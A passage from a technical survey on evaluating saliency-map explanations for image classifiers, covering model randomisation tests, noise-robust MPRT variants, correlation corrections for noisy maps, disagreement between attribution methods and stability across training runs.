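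This is correct, and it answers the original question of whether a map is independent of the model. But it does not mean that a larger change is better. A program could use the network's weights as the seed of a random number generator and display the output as a saliency map. The weights would completely determine this map, and changing any of them would change every pixel. Yet the map would contain no useful information about the prediction.

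The defence also fails for methods that draw random samples, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, because their maps can change even when the weights do not. Researchers can check this by running the method twice on the trained model with different random seeds. If those two maps have a correlation of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the maps from before and after randomisation shows only a small effect of the weights.

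A method can also pass because it has a rule that empties its map when the weights are random. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute Gradient × Input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive or the lowest negative score there. With 1,000 classes and unrelated random gradients, this rule keeps only about two pixels in a thousand, so the map becomes almost blank. In their experiments on VGG-19, this happened after randomising any single layer. An empty map is a reasonable explanation for a network that has learned nothing, but the large change comes mainly from the competition between classes and does not establish that the trained network's map is accurate.

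### A pass or a fail, but not a ranking

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods, partly because of noise and partly because some of the model's behaviour survives randomisation. A method that reflects the surviving behaviour faithfully produces explanations that change less than those of a method that misses it.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a method passes the test. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomised one layer at a time in five image classifiers and counted a method as sensitive if its average SSIM was no higher than 0.99. They took this value from research on when people see two pictures as practically identical. All seven methods, including Guided Backpropagation, passed on all five networks. With such a lenient threshold, a method passes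 even if its maps barely change.

Some recent work still treats a larger change as better. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. It interprets higher scores as stronger dependence on the learned weights, but a map of random numbers would score close to 1, the maximum. The test also uses a single seed and 32 images, so differences between methods could partly reflect one draw of the random weights.

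The randomised network can instead serve as a null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a finding from a trained network with the results of the same analysis on networks with random weights. For saliency maps, this could mean measuring how well each map overlaps with the object and checking whether the trained network's maps do better than those from the random networks. Noise would then no longer help a method, because noisy maps from the trained network would overlap with the object no better than chance. The paper calls this kind of correction a low bar.

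*GNN-VIEW* (2026) tests explanations of a weather-forecasting model by randomising all its weights with five different seeds and computing Integrated Gradients for each version. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, and both kinds of map with the input. If the trained and random maps resemble the input as much as they resemble each other, the shared input is a likely cause of the similarity.

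The table below combines the randomisation test with checks of whether the trained model's maps differ between classes and whether each map stays the same when the image changes slightly.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Maps stay similar after randomisation and hardly differ between classes | The method ignores the later layers | Do not use it to explain why the model chose one class over another |
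| Maps stay similar after randomisation but differ between classes | The image or surviving features keep the maps similar | Compare the score with that of the input multiplied by random vectors |
| Maps change after randomisation, and both are repeatable | The signal depends on the weights | Test faithfulness on the trained model |
| Maps change after randomisation, but at least one is not repeatable | Noise could account for much of the change | Reduce the noise and repeat the test |

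## Randomisation tests that allow for noise

Hedström and colleagues made two variants of the model randomisation test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), to reduce the advantage that noise gives some methods. Smooth MPRT averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing it. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison and measures whether the scores within a map become more evenly spread when the model is randomised. Hedström, Weber and colleagues had presented both tests at a 2023 workshop in *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

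### Averaging the maps before comparing them

Smooth MPRT makes $N$ copies of an image $x$ and adds different Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ to each. It computes a map for every copy, first with the trained model $f$ and then with the randomised model $\hat f$, and compares the two averages:

$$q=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N M_f(x+\varepsilon_k),\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N M_{\hat f}(x+\varepsilon_k)\Big).$$

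Here $M_f$ is the map for model $f$, and $\rho$ is a similarity score. Hedström and colleagues used SSIM after dividing each map by its root mean square.

They randomised the layers from the input towards the output (bottom-up randomisation), which avoids leaving the trained lower layers intact. When they ran the original test in both directions, SSIM fell faster with bottom-up randomisation and the methods differed less, though their ranking hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+ (LRP with $\beta=0$) had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, but their maps changed more in the bottom-up version, as expected of methods whose maps depend mainly on the early layers.

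Hedström and colleagues then compared Smooth MPRT with the original test, using seven attribution methods and 1,000 ImageNet images. With 50 copies per image, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, such as the absolute gradient and SmoothGrad, but hardly at all for LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation. This is the pattern to expect if noise had been lowering the scores, because maps that are already clean have little noise to remove.

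The methods' SSIM scores still differed widely. The largest difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

To choose $N$, they tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and measured the area under the curve of similarity against the number of randomised layers. The area changed steeply up to 50 copies and only slightly after that, so they recommend 50. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so a full test covers 17 versions of the model. With 50 copies, it needs 850 maps per image instead of 17.

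### Why the gap between methods shrank so little

The gap shrank by about 10% on VGG-16 and 8% on ResNet-18. Noise could have caused more than a tenth of the original gap if the averaging removed only some of the noise.

In the earlier example of two equally insensitive methods, noise caused the whole gap in correlation. The clean method had a correlation of 0.8, and the noisy one, with a signal share of 0.25, had 0.2. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise would raise the noisy method's signal share to 0.94 and its correlation to 0.75, so the gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.05. Even with an initial signal share of 0.03, the gap would shrink from 0.78 to 0.31. The measured reductions are much smaller than these.

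The results for larger $N$ are also evidence against independent noise as the main cause. With an initial signal share of 0.03, going from 50 to 300 copies would raise the noisy method's correlation from 0.49 to 0.72. The measured curves were nearly flat over that range, so averaging had probably removed most of the noise it could.

The remaining gap may therefore reflect real differences in how the methods respond to the weights, but it could also contain noise that is similar in every copy, such as grid patterns from strided convolutions. If the noise in any two copies had a correlation of about 0.69, averaging 50 copies would shrink the gap in the example by only 10%, and using more would hardly shrink it further.

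Faint input noise could have the same effect, and the paper's experiments may have used it. The formula in the supplement sets the noise's standard deviation to 0.2 divided by the range of pixel values, whereas Smilkov and colleagues multiplied 0.2 by the range. After the usual ImageNet preprocessing, the range is about 4.7, so the standard deviation is 0.04 by the supplement's formula and 0.94 by theirs. The printed formula is probably a slip. But if the experiments used it, the noisy copies of each image were nearly identical, and averaging them could have left much of the shattering noise.

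The size of the gap is also a crude summary because it depends only on the two methods furthest apart, so the other methods' similarity scores can rise without changing it. Not every rise in SSIM comes from removing noise, either. Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for the absolute gradient and SmoothGrad. If they did so before averaging, positive and negative noise could not cancel, and SSIM could rise just because both models have larger gradients around the same edges.

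A more direct approach is to measure the noise that remains. For each model, a researcher can compute a second average from 50 new copies and correlate it with the first, which gives the signal share of the averaged map. If the shares are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the correlation between the signals is approximately

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{s_A s_B}}.$$

Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation. If the averaged maps have a correlation of 0.49 and each has a signal share of 0.61, the corrected correlation is about 0.8. The correction applies to ordinary correlations, not to SSIM, and becomes unstable when the shares are small. It also treats noise that repeats from copy to copy as signal.

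### Whether to remove the noise at all

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, and that removing it before the test could misrepresent how the method performs in use. Anyone looking at a plain gradient map sees the noise too.

For the signed gradient, Smooth MPRT is the same as running the original test on SmoothGrad, so a good result is weak evidence about the unsmoothed map. When SmoothGrad itself is the method under test, its maps are averaged twice. In these experiments SmoothGrad used 20 samples, so each averaged map required 1,000 gradients.

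It makes sense to report both versions of the test. The original score describes the maps that users see, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much the result depends on noise that averaging can remove.

### Measuring entropy instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT needs only two maps per image, one from the trained model and one from a fully randomised copy. It sorts the scores in each map into $B$ bins, like a histogram, and computes the entropy

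$$\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is 0 when all the pixels fall into one bin, and reaches its maximum, $\ln B$, when they are spread evenly over all the bins. The test result is the relative rise in entropy,

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the trained model's map and $\hat e$ the randomised model's. A higher value counts as better. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins, after standard rules for choosing the number gave inconsistent results.

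They reason that a random network's output is more uncertain, with probability spread over more classes, so a faithful map of that network should contain less information. They applied the test to ten attribution methods and a control that produced random numbers. The models were VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The ranking differed considerably from that of the original test. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the best-known conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues. Random maps consistently ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings the basic LRP rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

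No method was best on all four tasks, and no method's maps reached the entropy of random maps, even when the model was fully randomised. Hedström and colleagues judge that all the methods did poorly in absolute terms and differed little from each other. But every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if the test is used only to check whether the weights affect the maps.

### What the entropy score responds to

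Shuffling the pixels of a saliency map does not change its histogram entropy, so histogram entropy cannot measure grain. The four 16-pixel maps A to D from the beginning each contain eight scores of +1 and eight of −1. They all have an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, although two are smooth and two look like static.

For the same reason, a score of zero does not show that the map stayed the same. A method that ignores the weights scores zero because it produces the same map twice, but a method that highlights the bird in the trained model and an equally large patch of sky in the random one also scores zero. A nonzero score does show that the map changed, provided the method uses no random sampling.

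The table gives the score for some simple cases with 50,000 pixels and 100 bins that cover the range from the lowest score in the map to the highest.

| Trained model's map | Randomised model's map | Efficient MPRT score |
|---|---|---|
| Any map that is not blank | The same map | 0 |
| Any map that is not blank | The same scores in different places | 0 |
| Uniform random numbers | New uniform random numbers | About 0 |
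| Any map that is not blank | A blank map | −1 |
| Normally distributed noise with one extreme pixel | Normally distributed noise without it | 0.74 |

Random maps score about 0 because their entropy is nearly at the maximum both before and after randomisation. Any method whose maps lose entropy ranks below them, so random maps are not always last. Grad-CAM could lose entropy because it sets negative values to zero, which leaves the map blank if the random weights make the sum negative everywhere. The method by Gupta and Arora would score close to −1 because its maps become almost blank when the weights are random. But a blank map suits a network that has learned nothing, so a faithful map need not gain entropy.

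In a map of normally distributed noise, the scores extend a little over 4 standard deviations to either side of the mean, and the entropy is about 3.9. In the last row, a single pixel with a score 40 standard deviations above the mean makes the bins cover a range five times as wide. Nearly all the other pixels then fall into about a fifth of the bins, which lowers the entropy to 2.2. Hedström and colleagues list implicit normalisation as an advantage of the histogram, but this normalisation relies on the minimum and maximum, the same unstable values that they advise against using to scale maps for SSIM.

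The starting entropy also limits how high a method can score. With 100 bins the maximum is $\ln 100=4.61$, so a map that starts at 4.0 can score at most

$$\frac{4.61-4.0}{4.0}=0.15,$$

while a map that starts at 2.0 can score up to 1.30. Suppose that randomisation raises both maps halfway to the maximum. The first scores 0.08 and the second 0.65, more than eight times as much.

Hedström and colleagues see accounting for the starting entropy as an advantage of the score, because they expect it to make methods more comparable. But the score may penalise noisy methods because of how it is defined. Noise often spreads the attribution values over many bins, which leaves little room for entropy to rise, whereas a map with a few bright edges on a dark background starts with low entropy. This may partly explain why Guided Backpropagation overtook the gradient, but a few extreme pixels can also give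 a very noisy gradient map a low entropy. Publishing the two entropies alongside the score would let readers check.

Hedström and colleagues warn that the result may also vary with the size of the objects in the images. A map that correctly highlights a small object has most of its pixels in the lowest bins, so its entropy has more room to rise than that of a map of an object that fills the picture.

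### Reliability scores

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests using MetaQuantus, which checks how a test's results respond to small and large disturbances. It adds noise to the images or the model's weights. Noise too weak to change the predictions should leave the test's scores and its ranking of methods the same. Disruptive noise should change the distribution of the scores and make the methods score worse. The reliability score averages these four criteria over image noise and weight noise, and a perfect score is 1.

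They calculated it for four sets of attribution methods on each of the four tasks, and the table averages their results over the tasks. For the original test and Smooth MPRT, they used the correlation between maps at full randomisation. GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients, draws baselines and points along the path at random.

| Methods in the set | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
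|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient), LRP-z+, Input × Gradient | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM, basic LRP, Guided Backpropagation | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, basic LRP, Saliency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The average score over all 16 combinations is 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.65 for Efficient MPRT. Each new test did worse than the original in four combinations. For Smooth MPRT, these were the four tasks with the set of Saliency, LRP-z+ and Input × Gradient. This is surprising because two of these three methods tend to be noisy, so smoothing should help them most. But the differences were small, from 0.001 on VGG-16 to 0.043 on Fashion-MNIST, and all were smaller than one standard deviation of the original test's score.

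The advantage of Efficient MPRT comes almost entirely from the small networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the original test. On the two ImageNet models, it averaged 0.625, compared with 0.623 for the original. Someone who explains full-size image classifiers therefore has little reason to prefer it for its reliability.

A test can also be reliable in this sense without being accurate. If it always ranked the noisiest method first, its ranking would be very stable and it would do well on that criterion, but it would be wrong every time. Another criterion uses p-values from a statistical test of whether the score distributions differ. P-values depend on the number of images as well as the size of the difference, so they are a poor measure of how similar two distributions are.

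### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both tests are available in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. According to the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab's *Releases* page, version 0.5.0 introduced them, version 0.5.1 fixed bugs in Efficient MPRT, and version 0.5.3 fixed a bug in Smooth MPRT. Anyone who publishes results from Quantus should therefore state the version.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied Efficient MPRT to classifiers of satellite images. It had a reliability score of 0.68, which tied for second place among ten evaluation measures. Random maps did not come last on any of the three datasets:

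| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random maps | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

(Random maps should score about 0 by the original formula, so the paper appears to have rescaled the results.)

The same study also used SSIM to measure how much each method's maps differ between classes. Random maps ranked first on every dataset, scoring 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. Entropy therefore removes the large advantage that SSIM gives to noise, but it does not rank random maps last. The paper cautions that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid.

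Neither test has become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, cites Hedström and colleagues in its entry on the randomisation test, but allows SSIM, correlation or any other suitable similarity score. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still asked for one of the original checks by Adebayo and colleagues in their reporting checklist. They recommended Quantus, but only for measuring faithfulness and stability.

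Some recent papers run the original test on maps that are already smooth. *FedXCrop* (2026) did this with SmoothGrad on a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. The average Spearman correlation with the original maps was 0.75 after the output layer was randomised, 0.81 after the next block, and 0.26 after the whole network. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.39 after the first step. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. A high score for an averaged map is consistent with the results of Smooth MPRT, but the contribution of averaging can't be determined without the plain gradient for comparison.

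Smooth maps can also make a similarity score too high. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps for 28 examples before and after fully randomising a vision transformer. For the model's built-in explanations, the cosine similarity was 0.96, but the rank correlation was −0.16. The overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps was 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was high because smooth, positive maps have a large mean in common.

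The paper therefore gives more weight to the measures with a known chance level. This is sensible for smooth maps but doesn't help with noisy ones, because noise also brings the rank correlation and the overlap down to chance. The paper also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures. Its results do not support this, since the overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.23, the second highest of six methods.

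As a control in its randomisation test, *GNN-VIEW* also compares the random models' maps with one another, which shows how much similarity to expect from the input and the architecture alone. For Integrated Gradients, maps from trained and random models were less alike than maps from different random models, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to the learned weights. The test used ordinary correlation because most scores were close to zero, which would have inflated the Spearman correlation.

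With this control, a method that produces pure noise gets no credit for responding to training, because both of its correlations are zero. But the control does not correct for a difference in noise between the trained and random models. Suppose the signals in any two maps have a correlation of 0.6, whichever models they come from. If the random models' maps have a signal share of 0.8 and the trained model's map has 0.3, the random maps correlate at $0.6\times0.8=0.48$ with one another, but only at $0.6\times\sqrt{0.8\times0.3}=0.29$ with the trained one. The method would seem to respond to training even though only the amount of noise had changed. Measuring the signal share of each model's maps would reveal this.

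## Comparing methods with one another, across training runs and with known answers

Noise also distorts comparisons that don't involve a randomised model. If two attribution methods have independent noise, their maps look less alike than the underlying signals are. Methods that use the same gradient also share its noise, which can make their maps agree. Maps from different training runs are even harder to compare, because the models may have learned different things.

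### Correcting for unreliable maps

The correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman proposed for unreliable measurements, also works for comparing two methods. It divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{s_As_B}$, where the reliabilities $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the signal shares of the two methods' saliency maps. If two methods have an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is $0.30/\sqrt{0.225}=0.63$, so the signals are much more strongly correlated than the maps.

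To estimate the reliabilities, a researcher can correlate each method's maps of two noisy copies of the image, as before. If both methods use the same two copies, this gives four maps, $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes, uses repeated measurements in this way and combines all four correlations between the two quantities:

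$$r=\frac{\big(r_{A_1B_1}\,r_{A_2B_2}\,r_{A_1B_2}\,r_{A_2B_1}\big)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{r_{A_1A_2}\,r_{B_1B_2}}}.$$

The result then does not depend on which copy comes first. All the correlations have to come from the noisy copies, because a map of the clean image may have a different signal share. If the method draws random samples, each copy also needs a new random seed.

The correction is unstable when reliabilities are low. In a simulation of psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. A saliency map has thousands of pixels, so chance matters less, but dividing by a small number still magnifies any error. With an observed correlation of 0.10 and reliabilities of 0.03 and 0.90, the corrected value is 0.61. The corrected value would be 1.05 if the lower reliability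 were really 0.01, and 0.47 if it were 0.05. It is better to smooth maps this noisy before comparing them.

### Noise that two methods share

Measurement error can also raise a correlation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that Spearman's formula holds only when the errors are uncorrelated and add to the true values. For two maps with different signal shares, whose noise has correlation $c$, the earlier formula for correlated noise becomes

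$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{s_As_B}+c\sqrt{(1-s_A)(1-s_B)}.$$

Suppose that the signals are unrelated ($r=0$), both signal shares are 0.25 and $c=0.8$. The maps then have a correlation of 0.6, all of it from shared noise. Spearman's correction would raise this to 2.4, which is impossible for a correlation, so the mistake is easy to notice. With signal shares of 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.32 and the corrected one 0.53, which looks plausible even though the signals are still unrelated.

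Comparing maps across copies avoids much of this problem. Shattering noise changes with the input, so method A's map of one copy and method B's map of the other should share little of it. The numerator of the correction can then use only these two correlations:

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{r_{A_1B_2}\,r_{A_2B_1}}}{\sqrt{r_{A_1A_2}\,r_{B_1B_2}}}.$$

If $r_{A_1B_1}$ is much higher than $r_{A_1B_2}$, the methods share noise. Grid patterns still count as signal.

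Shared noise can make the gradient and Gradient × Input correlate strongly even when neither map contains any information about the image, depending on how the image is preprocessed and whether the maps keep their signs. Suppose that the gradient is pure white noise. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two maps have a correlation of 0.87. If preprocessing shifts the pixel values so that they follow a normal distribution around zero, multiplying by the input reverses half the signs and the correlation falls to 0. Taking the absolute values of both maps then raises it to 0.62.

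### Why published comparisons find disagreement

Disagreement between methods is a practical problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most judged agreement by the top features, their order and their signs, and all but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

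Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. On two tabular datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about loan applicants, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly with each other.

This pattern appeared even in logistic regression, where gradient noise cannot be the cause. The gradient of a logistic regression model is always a positive multiple of the same weights, so SmoothGrad ranks the features exactly as the gradient does. With a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients also give identical rankings, because both multiply the weights by the input. The two pairs therefore disagree because the first measures how strongly the output responds to a feature, while the second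 measures how much the feature contributed.

On photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on the type of feature. With a ResNet-18 and 1,449 images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement varies with how finely the image is divided. Noise would produce this pattern because it partly cancels within a superpixel.

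But the two pairs differ in other ways. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide superpixels and fit a linear model to the changes in output, so they should agree more than most pairs. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the distance from the baseline, and SmoothGrad does not. This difference can bring a signed correlation to zero without any noise, as in the white-noise example. SmoothGrad also averaged 200 samples, which should have removed most of the noise that varies between copies. A fairer test would average the gradient-based maps over the same superpixels and check whether they agree.

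The median correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite from this work therefore reflects at least two kinds of disagreement. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreement to five choices: how a method represents a missing feature, which baseline it uses, which path it follows from the baseline, how it changes the input, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Correcting for noise cannot make methods agree when they differ in these choices.

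High agreement between methods is not evidence that they are accurate. Two methods that both highlight edges would agree closely even if the model ignored the edges. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, three related methods and attention weights on language tasks. Most pairs disagreed, and the paper concludes that rank correlation does not measure a method's quality.

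### Maps from different training runs

Networks that differ only in their random choices during training can reach the same accuracy and still have very different saliency maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, all with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

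$$s=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the part of the map that varies between networks is larger than the part they share. For the input gradient, the ratio was 0.589.

The ratio also gives the similarity to expect between two runs. Write each map as the shared part $\mu$ plus an independent deviation. The average dot product of two maps is then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and the average squared length of a map is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. The expected cosine similarity is approximately

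$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

The cosine similarities in the table were calculated from the published ratios for Imagenette using this formula. Woerl and colleagues did not measure them.

| Method | Ratio, ResNet-18 | Expected cosine | Ratio, ResNet-101 | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.26 | 0.444 | 0.16 |
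| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.32 | 0.470 | 0.18 |
| DeepLift | 0.650 | 0.30 | 0.587 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 | 0.327 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.982 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 0.58 | 1.253 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 0.85 | 3.171 | 0.91 |

(These values are slightly too high, because the average of 30 maps still contains a thirtieth of the variance between runs. For the gradient on ResNet-18, correcting for this lowers the cosine from 0.26 to 0.24.)

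Top-layer Grad-CAM seems far more stable than the other methods, but some of its advantage may come from having no negative scores, which raises the cosine similarity even between unrelated maps. An ordinary correlation would be a fairer measure. Woerl and colleagues also computed SSIM for four images, and the ranking was similar except that LIME did somewhat worse. In some cases, they found that even top-layer Grad-CAM maps differed enough between runs to suggest different interpretations.

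They then varied the architecture on Fashion-MNIST, training 20 networks for each combination of one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's width and fell with depth. Adding nonlinearity, through either ReLUs or max-pooling, had the largest effect and lowered the ratio sharply.

Gradient shattering would predict the effects of depth and nonlinearity, but not the effect of width, because width cancels in the theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues. The results for nonlinearity could also arise because training a one-layer linear classifier is a convex problem, so every run should approach the same solution, while nonlinear networks can settle on many different ones. The experiment compares different networks at the same input, whereas shattering concerns one network's gradients at different inputs.

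Much of the difference between runs must come from random choices other than the starting weights, such as the order of the training images. In a separate experiment, giving all the ResNet-18 networks the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. By the same formula, the expected cosine rises only from 0.33 to 0.41.

### Noise or real differences between models

Two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features, in which case accurate maps should differ. Woerl and colleagues say that variation between networks' maps does not make the maps wrong. When they viewed maps from several networks in sequence, part of the variation seemed to come from networks focusing on different features of the same class.

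Measuring each network's signal share shows whether gradient maps from two runs differ because of noise or because the networks respond to different things. Suppose the maps have a correlation of 0.26. If each map has a signal share of 0.26, the corrected correlation is 1, and noise explains the entire difference. If each has a signal share of 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.29, and the networks do respond to different things.

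The SmoothGrad results suggest that real differences between networks matter. Averaging over noisy copies of the input should remove noise that varies between nearby inputs, but it hardly changed the ratio for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18. This evidence is limited because Woerl and colleagues used 10% of the validation images for Integrated Gradients and only 50 images for the smoothed version. They also did not measure how repeatable each network's maps were.

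Whether to average maps over several networks depends on the purpose. Someone auditing one deployed classifier needs that classifier's map, and averaging over other networks would hide its peculiarities. A scientist who uses classifiers to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease wants the features that most networks find. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging maps over independently trained networks for the scientist's purpose. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. For the gradient on ResNet-18, two such averages would have an expected cosine of 0.91.

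Coarse summaries of an explanation are often more reproducible than its details. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) computed gradient attributions for neural networks that plan delivery routes, using four training runs of each network. Two runs agreed on the most important stop about half the time. They agreed on the most important group of features 95–99% of the time for one architecture, but about 63% of the time for some others. Agreement on groups may be higher partly because there are fewer groups than stops to choose from, so such figures need to appear alongside the agreement expected by chance.

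Results for the same method can also vary between studies. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained networks to predict how people would judge an image's authenticity, using ten random seeds per architecture. LIME maps had an average pixel correlation of about 0.85 between runs, well above the expected cosine of 0.50 on Imagenette. A method's stability therefore has to be measured on the model and task in question.

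With very little data, chance can determine which features a saliency method selects. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select biological features that might indicate heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the selections overlapped no more than random selections would, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. When the starting weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, the index was higher, at 0.13 to 0.30, so the ranking depended more on the starting weights than on the training samples. A statistical test selected the same features for every seed, as it had to, because it does not use one.

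### Images with a known answer

A synthetic task can provide a correct map to compare against. For *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 65 × 65 pixel images of circular and square frames and trained a convolutional network to decide which shape covered more area. They work in climate science, but these images contain no climate data. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified just over 99% of the test images correctly.

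In the known answer, every pixel in a square frame counts towards "square", every pixel in a circular frame counts equally against it, and the background has no effect. Mamalakis and colleagues correlated each method's map with this answer on example images.

| Method | Correlation with the known answer |
|---|---|
| LRP with $\beta=0$ | 0.1–0.2 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
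| Composite LRP with a flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 |

PatternAttribution uses the training data to separate the informative part of an image from the rest. Composite LRP combines the basic rule and LRP-β, as described earlier, here with $\beta=0$. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs, which makes the map coarser.

LRP with $\beta=0$ produced smooth maps but came last because it gave circles and squares the same sign. In one example, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. A map that marked all three frames perfectly but scored them all +1 would have a correlation of 0.19 with the known answer. The shared sign can therefore explain the low result without any noise. Dropping the signs before the comparison would have put this method near the top.

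Noise could explain the result for Gradient × Input. The known answer contains no noise, so only the method's reliability enters the correction. A method whose signal matched the known answer perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{s_A}$ with that answer, so correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 would mean a signal share of 0.25 to 0.36. But the signal may also differ from the known answer. Even a highly accurate network could recognise squares by their corners and circles by their curves instead of counting pixels, and an accurate map of that network would not score every pixel in a frame equally.

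Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the gradient's noise to shattering, even though their network has fewer than ten layers. They did not test this by varying the depth, and the network's three max-pooling layers can also produce grain by themselves. In their second experiment, a network almost twice as deep counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps. They considered its gradient-based maps too noisy to comprehend. However, the two networks also used different data, and the deeper one had only 2,370 training samples and 62% accuracy, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the extra noise came from depth.

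They also found that the known answer depends on the baseline. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer so that the network's predictions stayed the same. The pixels in the frames were now zero, so Gradient × Input and most LRP variants gave them a score of zero, while the gradient did not change. Changing the units of the data can therefore make two methods disagree where they had agreed before.

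### Outlines drawn by people

Outlines of the relevant objects provide a weaker kind of known answer, because a network may use evidence outside them. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compared such outlines with maps from 11 networks on three datasets, with each network trained using three random seeds. One score was the share of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the outline, where *k* is the number of pixels in the outlined region. The other was the average of the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it.

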